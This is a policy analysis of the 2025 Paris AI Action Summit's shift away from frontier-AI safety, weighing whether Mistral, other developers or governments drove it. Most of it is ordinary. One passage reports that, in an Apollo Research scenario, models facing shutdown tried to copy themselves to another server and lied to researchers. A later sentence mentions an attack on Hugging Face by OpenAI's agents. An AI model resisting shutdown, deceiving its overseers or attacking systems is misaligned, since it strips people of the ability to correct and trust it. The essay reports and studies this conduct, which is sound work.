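Commentators usually give several causes for the move away from safety. In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape*, the Stanford political scientist Rob Reich first names French ambition, which he thinks made France determined to show that Europe could do more than regulate Californian companies. Scott (2025), in *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety*, puts more weight on new leadership in Washington and Brussels, and on governments everywhere, including China's, that wanted AI to help their economies grow.

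The order of events supports Reich's explanation. France's wish for investment and a stronger AI industry is the only one of these causes that clearly existed when France chose the summit's name and themes. It also explains the format. A small meeting of officials would have been better for negotiating limits on frontier models, but a summit with more than 1,000 guests was better for attracting investors, as CSIS points out. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* similarly describes the event as an attempt to make Europe a leading place to develop AI.

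The French agenda lost its most powerful potential critic when Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden in January 2025. Biden's government had strongly supported the Bletchley summit and pursued the same concerns at home. That month, Trump repealed Biden's main executive order on AI and replaced it with one aimed at removing barriers to innovation. If the Democrats had won the election, American diplomats might well have pressed for a passage on severe risks or asked about the missing thresholds.

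DeepSeek released its R1 model only weeks before the summit, so it affected the mood far more than the agenda. The model had reportedly cost a fraction of what leading American models did, and the New York Times described the summit as "buzzing" with talk of it. Europeans took it as a sign that a latecomer could still compete. That made caution less appealing, because a country that believes it can catch up has more to lose from slowing down. R1 also weakened the idea that a few American companies could control the technology by agreeing on safety rules among themselves.

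### Was the change justified?

Tasioulas and colleagues, who work on AI ethics at Oxford, called the Paris Statement "a welcome shift away" from rhetoric about existential threats. They preferred its concern with sustainability, human rights, inclusivity and especially the future of work. They argued that making AI good for workers requires strong competition law, incentives for companies to build tools that help workers instead of replacing them, and unions with a say in how employers use AI. They thought governments that treat AI policy mainly as a matter of safety were likely to neglect these measures. They still considered the summit a missed opportunity because the leading democracies failed to agree on a common approach to regulation.

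The trade-information platform eTrade for all called the shift from speculative long-term risks to immediate ones "a leap forward". Some researchers had criticised the focus on speculative risks at the time of the Bletchley summit. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor who attended, thought the attention to existential risk was "really problematic", and Margaret Mitchell, the chief AI ethics scientist at Hugging Face, said it had drowned out many other concerns.

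Writing in Tech Policy Press, Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University argues more narrowly that existential risk is a distraction from the real dangers of advanced models, including helping amateurs make chemical or biological weapons, spreading disinformation and carrying out cyber attacks. He praises the British and American institutes for checking OpenAI and Anthropic models for such risks before release, and wants that work to continue.

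MacCarthy's argument supports government testing, but it is a poor defence of the Paris summit. Disinformation is the only danger on his list that appears in the Statement. The signatories did not mention weapons or cyber attacks, and they did nothing to extend the testing he admires. France could have answered his complaint about Bletchley by dropping existential risk and keeping the other dangers.

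The Oxford argument is stronger because the summit did give more attention to jobs, energy and the concentration of power. It was the first of these summits at which governments discussed AI and energy. Nick Moës, who runs the AI governance non-profit The Future Society, called the energy observatory "an important step forward" and the public-interest platform "promising". But the observatories on energy and work only gather information, and the drafters had reduced their ambitions on jobs, rights and the environment before the summit began. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had no interest in playing down severe risks, found discussion of AI's current harms "notably muted" too. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which works largely on such harms, called the declaration "not strong enough" and regretted the absence of earlier safety commitments, according to UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration 'not strong enough'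 says Lovelace Institute* (2025).

Bengio said he fully embraced the French organisers' wider aim of spreading the benefits of AI to poorer countries. But he argued that if people lost control of very capable AI systems, the damage could be so severe that governments should take precautions before scientists agree on how likely it is, as they have done with some environmental threats and with human cloning.

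He also thought the evidence was growing. In December 2024, the testing organisation Apollo Research put leading models in a fictional scenario in which they faced shutdown. Some tried to copy themselves to another server and sometimes lied when the researchers asked why. The scenario was artificial and the copying failed, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often models would do this in ordinary use. But it is the kind of evidence that Bouverot said did not exist. In his account of the summit for The Guardian, Hurst (2025) describes dire warnings from two camps, one worried about future threats and the other about present ones. Bengio and Russell wanted a moratorium on building artificial general intelligence.

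Ó hÉigeartaigh's reply is the hardest for defenders of the French agenda to answer, because he can accept nearly everything they say about jobs, bias and inequality. Governments were already discussing those subjects in forums such as the United Nations, the OECD and the G20. The Bletchley series was meant to add a forum for extreme risks from the most advanced models. When France turned it into another broad meeting on AI, those risks lost their main forum.

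Even so, he didn't want the next summit, in India, to go back to Bletchley's goals. He thought that discussing severe risks, growth and inclusion together would confuse all three and produce weak results. Instead he proposed separate talks among security and technical experts, starting with the British and American institutes and gradually including allies and eventually China. This might also suit the Trump administration better, since rules for a few very advanced models would not affect most of the economy.

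He thought a major international AI security incident might make governments more willing to cooperate. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 did little damage, but it came much closer than anything known in February 2025 to the loss of control that Bouverot had set aside. The new channel between the American and Chinese governments for reporting AI incidents is the kind of narrow arrangement Ó hÉigeartaigh had in mind.

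## Did AI developers drive the shift away from safety, resist it or go along with it?

Most AI developers went along with the shift. The French government had its own reasons for moving the focus away from safety, and no public record shows a company asking it to do so. Mistral is the most likely exception. It had good access to Macron in the months when he decided to host the summit, and it already opposed rules aimed at the most capable models.

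### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations make different predictions about when companies acted, what they asked for in private and how they behaved in public.

| Explanation | Timing | Private requests | Public conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers drove the shift | Contact with officials before they decided | Play down severe risks, or drop planned measures | Praise for the new direction |
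| Developers resisted it | Objections while the organisers could still change the plan | Restore severe risks, or offers of stronger pledges | Criticism, even at some cost |
| Developers went along | Reactions after the decision | Other things, such as customers, sites and lighter rules | Speeches that suit the hosts |

AI developers' public praise in Paris is consistent with either driving the shift away from safety or going along with it. Timing and private requests could show which they did, but most of those requests have not been made public.

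The answer may also differ between decisions, because different people made them. Macron's office settled the agenda in the first half of 2024. Governments agreed on the text of the Paris Statement by early February 2025. Each developer decided for itself whether to promise anything new. A company could have influenced the agenda without reading a draft of the Statement.

### Cédric O and Mistral

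Cédric O advised Macron and the prime minister on the digital economy from May 2017, and was minister for digital affairs from March 2019 to May 2022. In April 2023 he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through his consulting firm, Nopeunteo, and he advised Mistral on public affairs until February 2024. The chairman of a parliamentary inquiry read out these dates before O testified in May 2026, and O did not dispute them, according to the transcript in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026).

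"Co-founder" probably overstates O's part in running Mistral. Arthur Mensch, who testified under oath the day before, named only Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix as his co-founders (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). O's biography at the Prairie Institute, a Paris centre for AI research, calls him a "non-executive co-founder". Fortune's *Mistral's secret powerbroker keeps Europe's AI hopes alive* (2025) lists him among the early major shareholders, alongside two entrepreneurs who advised the founders. Transformer cited his role as proof of a "revolving door" between the French government and industry. That is fair, since O is a former minister who held shares in Mistral and handled its public affairs, but he had stopped advising the company a year before the summit.

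O's departure does not rule out Mistral's influence on the summit, because he was probably still advising the company when Macron decided to hold it. On 5 February 2025, Anne Bouverot told members of parliament that Macron had made that decision more than a year earlier, after Bletchley (the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025)), which places it between November 2023 and early February 2024. In the same months, European governments finished negotiating the AI Act, and O and Mensch both sat on the French government's AI commission.

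The AI Act is the best evidence of what Mistral could get from the French state. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, reports that Mistral had 22 employees and was just over two months old when it met the head of the European Commission's digital department. Macron also invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Élysée. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that the "highest instance of the state" had announced a policy based on something he had said the week before.

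France, Germany and Italy then resisted binding rules for general-purpose models, and in December 2023 the negotiators dropped most of the obligations the European Parliament had wanted. Mensch called the result "perfectly manageable". Catherine Morin-Desailly, a centrist senator, accused O and Mistral of trying to weaken the law by influencing the French government's position, PYMNTS reports.

Corporate Europe Observatory adds that the French transparency authority had barred O from lobbying his former government colleagues after he left office. It also contrasts his campaign against the law with his statement as a minister in 2022 that "we need more regulation". O told the inquiry that his views hadn't changed at all. He still considers much of the law good, and he regretted the delay to its rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as products for children. He objects to the extra duties that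 apply to models trained with a great deal of computing power, regardless of how they are used. Those duties entered the negotiations only after he had left government, so his two positions are compatible.

O's objection matters more for the summit than whether he was consistent. He and Mistral opposed rules aimed at powerful models as such, and those models were also the subject of the Bletchley summit. A company that wants governments to regulate how models are used instead of the models themselves has little reason to want a summit about danger thresholds for models.

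Mistral therefore had a motive, access and the right timing, but there is no record that it discussed the summit's agenda with the Élysée. Macron had also promoted open AI for years before Mistral existed, so he may have needed little persuading. The most vivid evidence of influence is Polu's boast, but as a founder he had reason to exaggerate his own importance.

### The AI commission

Élisabeth Borne, then prime minister, appointed the AI commission in September 2023. The Hôtel de Matignon's *La Première ministre, Élisabeth Borne, a installé le premier comité* (2023), a press release from her office, names 15 members, including the two chairs, Bouverot and the economist Philippe Aghion. Three members worked for AI developers: Mensch of Mistral, Yann LeCun of Meta and Joëlle Barral of Google. A fourth, O, also had ties to Mistral, but the release describes him only as a consultant and former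 minister. Mistral therefore had connections to two members, as many as Google and Meta combined. Nobody on the list worked for OpenAI or Anthropic. The other members included several academics, a trade unionist and Martin Tisné, who later founded Current AI.

The Artificial Intelligence Commission reported in March 2024. In the English summary, *Our AI* (2024), it dismissed "horror scenarios" and wrote that "today's AI systems will not lead to the end of humanity". Few people at Bletchley would have disagreed, because they were mostly concerned about later systems. The summary mentions cyber attacks and disinformation and describes the concentration of technology in a few hands as a systemic risk, but it doesn't mention biological weapons or AI escaping human control.

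The commission's report proposed an international fund for public-interest AI with €500 million a year, an idea that was clearly taken up at the summit. Over five years that is €2.5 billion, almost the same as Current AI's target. Since Bouverot and Tisné went on to work on the summit, a company that persuaded the commission in 2023 could have influenced the summit's programme without any later lobbying.

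Other parts of the report are hard to explain if companies dictated it. The commission wanted a World AI Organization to set "binding standards for AI systems" and rules for auditing them. It wanted companies that invest in computing power to offer 1% of it to developing countries, and called for competition policy to stop a few firms dominating the market. Google and Meta had little to gain from any of this, and binding standards would have applied to Mistral too. The members served in a personal capacity, and their recommendations represent "a majority consensus", so Mensch, LeCun or Barral may have disagreed with some of them.

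The binding standards were dropped before Paris, but the fund was kept. Companies might have lobbied against the standards between March 2024 and the summit. But dozens of countries would also have struggled to agree on them, and they would have been unattractive to a president courting investors.

The membership is also ambiguous because the government chose it. LeCun was already a prominent sceptic of the more dramatic warnings about AI. If Borne's office wanted reassuring advice, the presence of company staff reflects the government's existing views rather than the companies' influence.

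### What companies asked for as the summit approached

Benoît Tabaka, who handles public policy for Google in France, testified to members of parliament beside Bouverot on 5 February 2025. He named three priorities for the summit: infrastructure, talent, and skills and adoption. He also said that unstable European rules, particularly on AI, were slowing investment in data centres. In answer to a question about ethics, he said that Google keeps its most powerful Gemini model closed so that it can control how people use it. He did not mention severe risks in that answer, though it would have been a natural point to raise them.

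Bouverot said at the same hearing that the summit had a clear economic aim, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. Tabaka's priorities suited that aim very well. But Bouverot was describing a plan that was already about a year old, so Tabaka's company seems more likely to have gone along with its hosts' plan than to have dictated it.

Industry groups were more direct in Brussels. On 17 January, eight digital lobbies complained to the European Commission about the AI Act's "increased regulatory burden" and short deadlines, according to Agence Europe's *Digital lobbies believe AI Act's "overly complex" implementation risks penalising EU*.

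The companies in the EU AI Champions Initiative, the private investment drive launched at the summit, considered it "paramount that we simplify regulations and remove barriers to AI scaling" and wanted the EU to harmonise its technology laws. They had excellent access to political leaders. General Catalyst's *Launching the 'EU AI Champions Initiative'* (2025) announced that talks with Ursula von der Leyen and several heads of government would follow immediately after the launch.

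The initiative's coordinator, Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, who runs General Catalyst in Europe, had also been part of the earlier campaign against the AI Act. In 2023 she started an open letter with O and René Obermann, the chairman of Airbus, in which 150 companies warned that the law would damage European competitiveness. Nordic Life Science's *60+ European companies launch the 'EU AI Champions Initiative'* reports that she was responsible for laying the groundwork for a "productive dialogue" at the summit. So the plan included talks between companies and governments about European rules.

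But none of this can have changed the summit's agenda or final text, because EU governments had already approved the Statement and the companies wanted changes to European law, which the summit had no power to make. They kept pressing for those changes in Brussels. The EU AI Champions Initiative also published an open letter titled "Stop the Clock", addressed to von der Leyen and three other commissioners.

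American industry groups also took advantage of the shift away from safety. On 12 March they asked Donald Trump to oppose foreign rules that could "impede U.S. AI innovators and deployers", according to Agence Europe's *Digital and tech industry urges Donald Trump to oppose European AI regulations*. Vance had already opposed similar rules in Paris a month earlier. The groups' letter shows that they supported his policy, but not that they had asked for it.

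### Who killed the AI Liability Directive?

On 11 February, the last day of the summit, the European Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the AI Liability Directive, a law it had proposed in 2022 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. For example, a job applicant wrongly rejected by an AI tool can't see how the tool works, so proving what went wrong is very difficult. Under the directive, a court could have ordered the company to disclose technical documents and, in some cases, presumed that the company's fault caused the harm unless it showed otherwise.

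The withdrawal matters because the threat of being sued gives companies a financial reason to prevent harm. Yoshua Bengio had said in Paris that they lacked such a reason.

Industry had lobbied against the AI Liability Directive. The eight lobbies wrote on 17 January that it "may not be necessary". Twelve days later a larger coalition called on the EU to withdraw it, arguing that it would add legal uncertainty and harm competitiveness (MedTech Europe's *Industry Coalition Calls for Withdrawal of AI Liability Directive* (2025)). The software companies' association BSA (2025) promoted the appeal, as did the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, which cited the Draghi report on European competitiveness (AmCham EU's *Industry calls for the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*). The Commission agreed to withdraw the directive 13 days after the coalition's appeal.

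Axel Voss, the German MEP preparing the Parliament's work on the directive, had opened a consultation on it only that month. He blamed the decision to drop it on "pressure from industry lobbyists", IAPP reports, and told Euronews that the move "benefits only Big Tech".

There are two other explanations for the decision. *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation* (Datta and Hartmann, 2025) connects it with Vance's speech. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of digital policy, denied that American pressure was the reason and said the EU wanted to become more competitive by cutting red tape, according to *Europe dials back AI rules and officials deny U.S. influence* (Gülen, 2025). Vance spoke on the day of the decision, which left very little time for his speech to change the Commission's programme for the year, although EU officials already knew what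 the US government thought of their rules.

The other explanation for the withdrawal of the EU's proposed AI liability directive is that few governments supported it. The Commission's official reason was "no foreseeable agreement". In *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, the law firm Bird & Bird says EU governments generally lacked interest from the start, partly because the EU was also extending its product liability law to software. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) acknowledges that American opposition may have had some influence but says the directive's prospects looked poor even before the summit.

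Government indifference could have defeated the directive without any lobbying. It explains the timing less well, because the Commission had updated the proposal as recently as July 2024. A new Commission that wanted fewer rules took office that December, and the industry coalition gave it a good opportunity to act and an argument it could use. The companies probably contributed to the outcome, but nobody has shown that their influence was decisive.

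Even if they did, it would be difficult to blame frontier developers in particular, because the coalition spoke for companies "of all sizes" that develop or use AI, including makers of medical devices. The Commission also hadn't given up on safety rules altogether. Fortune (2025) reports that von der Leyen spoke immediately after Vance and defended the AI Act, saying AI "has to be safe".

### What governments wanted

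OpenAI executives told Axios that in private meetings, government leaders cared more about getting massive data centres built in their countries than about safety. If that is true, governments drove the shift and companies had little need to persuade them.

OpenAI is an interested party, since it had announced the Stargate data-centre project only weeks before and its account suggests that others chose to leave out safety. The leaders it met were also likely to ask about what it could offer them, such as data centres. Ministers worried about biological weapons may prefer to talk to a safety institute. The executives also described only what the leaders brought up, not what they had brought up themselves.

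The account is still believable because it matches what governments did in public, which is better evidence than the testimony. Macron spent much of the summit promoting investment, and Bouverot had openly described the summit's economic purpose.

The AI commission's report helps explain why French officials felt this way. Between 2001 and 2022, wealth per head grew by 29% in the United States and 14% in France. The commission estimated that AI could raise French GDP by €250 to €420 billion after ten years, and warned of a "historic downgrade" if France missed out. A government that believes these figures has a strong reason to hold an investment summit, regardless of what a start-up's founder tells the president.

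### Did any developer try to restore safety?

The public criticism from Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis came too late to change the programme. OpenAI, in its post before the summit, did not ask the organisers for anything on severe risk.

In early February, several companies published safety frameworks they had promised nine months earlier. This was the nearest thing to resistance before the summit, but keeping that promise doesn't show that the companies objected to the new agenda. The frameworks gave the hosts something concrete to discuss. Wildeford welcomed them as a sign that voluntary commitments were working and credited the summit with encouraging them.

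The lack of a public protest is only weak evidence that nobody resisted the shift away from safety, because private resistance would leave little trace. For example, a company delegate may have argued for a session on danger thresholds in one of the summit's working groups and lost.

The summit's priorities were public by July 2024. A complaint from Anthropic that summer would have put some pressure on the organisers, and other governments could have taken it up then.

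### Do safety rules protect the biggest companies?

Vance suggested in Paris that large companies ask for safety rules to keep out competitors. If he was right, the biggest developers would be expected to have resisted the shift away from safety, because it took away an argument they could use to get such rules.

Wildeford replied that large technology companies mostly lobby against regulation. He thought Vance was right that Europe had too much regulation, but wrong to see safety concerns as mainly a plot to benefit Big Tech. He pointed out that Meta does not spend its large lobbying budget asking for rules.

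Mensch's 2026 testimony supports part of Vance's argument. He said that regulation favours big companies because only they can absorb the cost. Mistral employed five people to deal with compliance, or 0.5% of its staff of about 1,000, which he found annoying but manageable. At a ten-person start-up, a single compliance officer would be 10% of the staff.

Both arguments can be true, because a rule can hurt small companies more than large ones and still cost the large ones money. Large companies will then support the rule only if the advantage over competitors is worth more than the expense. The campaigns in early 2025 suggest that they usually thought it wasn't, since their trade associations asked for fewer rules in both Brussels and Washington.

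Vance's argument is also weaker for frontier models than for technology in general. Under the AI Act, the strictest duties for general-purpose models apply only above a threshold of computing power, and Corporate Europe Observatory believed that GPT-4 was the only model above it in March 2024. A rule like this mostly doesn't affect start-ups. O responds that powerful models will become easier to train, so smaller companies will eventually cross the threshold too. That is a reason to raise the threshold over time, but not to exempt the largest models from rules.

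Anthropic best fits Vance's suggestion that large AI companies want safety rules to hold back competitors, because it asked governments to enforce transparency that it already practised. But it was the exception among the large developers in Paris. If safety rules were so useful against competitors, OpenAI and Google would have had good reason to ask for them too.

### The agenda, the Statement and the pledges

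The table grades the main evidence by how well it separates the three explanations.

| Evidence | Bears on | Points towards | How well it separates the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| France chose the summit's name and priorities by July 2024 | Agenda | Companies' speeches in 2025 did not drive the shift | Very well for the speeches; not at all for Mistral's earlier contacts |
| O's work for Mistral, and its campaign on the AI Act | Agenda | Mistral helped to drive it | Fairly well, but the proven influence concerns a different decision |
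| Company staff on the AI commission | Agenda | Mistral, Google or Meta helped to drive it | Poorly, because the government chose the members |
| The commission's call for binding standards | Agenda | Companies did not dictate the report | Fairly well |
| OpenAI's account of its private meetings | Agenda and pledges | Developers went along | Poorly, because OpenAI is an interested party |
| Demands by the EU AI Champions and other industry groups | European law | Companies drove deregulation | Well for European law; poorly for the summit |
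| Anthropic's criticism | Agenda and pledges | Resistance | Poorly, because it came at the end |

There is fairly strong evidence that the American laboratories did not drive the shift away from safety in the summit's agenda. France wanted to weaken their dominance, and although Google and Meta each had an employee on France's AI commission, the two companies are unlikely to have written some of its proposals.

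Mistral is different because it and the French government both wanted a French company able to compete with the Americans. The company probably strengthened a view that Macron already held. Germany's Aleph Alpha played a similar part in the dispute over the AI Act, meeting ministers and state secretaries 12 times in six months, but it had no comparable connection to the French organisers.

The national and American companies had some ties, though. Microsoft invested €15 million in Mistral in early 2024. Corporate Europe Observatory cites the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, who reported that the American companies had lobbied less late in the AI Act negotiations because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. The American companies could benefit from Mistral's access in Paris without asking Mistral for anything.

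No public evidence shows that a company asked for a change to the wording of the Paris Statement. The omissions suited developers, but the text placed no duties on them anyway, so they had little reason to spend effort on it. The best explanation is that developers went along with the shift away from safety, and some may not have cared about it.

Developers bear more responsibility for the missing pledges than for any other decision, because nobody else could make pledges on their behalf. Wildeford blames the French government, arguing that companies won't do more without public pressure, which explains the companies' behaviour quite well. They could be said to have driven this part of the shift if France had asked for a new pledge and a company had refused, but there is no sign of that. Going along with the shift was still enough to leave the summit without new pledges.

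### Which records would settle it?

The most useful records would be the Élysée's diaries and correspondence with Mistral from November 2023 to July 2024. A note from Mensch or O asking Macron to keep severe risks off the programme would show that Mistral helped drive the change. If the two sides discussed only chips, money and the AI Act, the case against Mistral would be much weaker.

Several other sets of documents would help:

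- The minutes of the summit's working groups would show whether any developer asked for a session on danger thresholds. A request from Anthropic or Google DeepMind in the autumn of 2024 would be the first good evidence of resistance.
- Drafts of the Paris Statement, with the comments on them, would show whether companies tried to add or remove anything.
- Letters between the organisers and the companies that signed the Seoul commitments would show whether France ever asked for new pledges, and who declined.
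- The European Commission's internal notes on the liability directive from January 2025 would show whether officials had already given up on it before the industry coalition wrote to them.
- Companies' comments on drafts of the EU's code of practice, which experts were writing at the time of the summit, would show what each developer wanted on severe risks when the subject was binding law instead of a speech.
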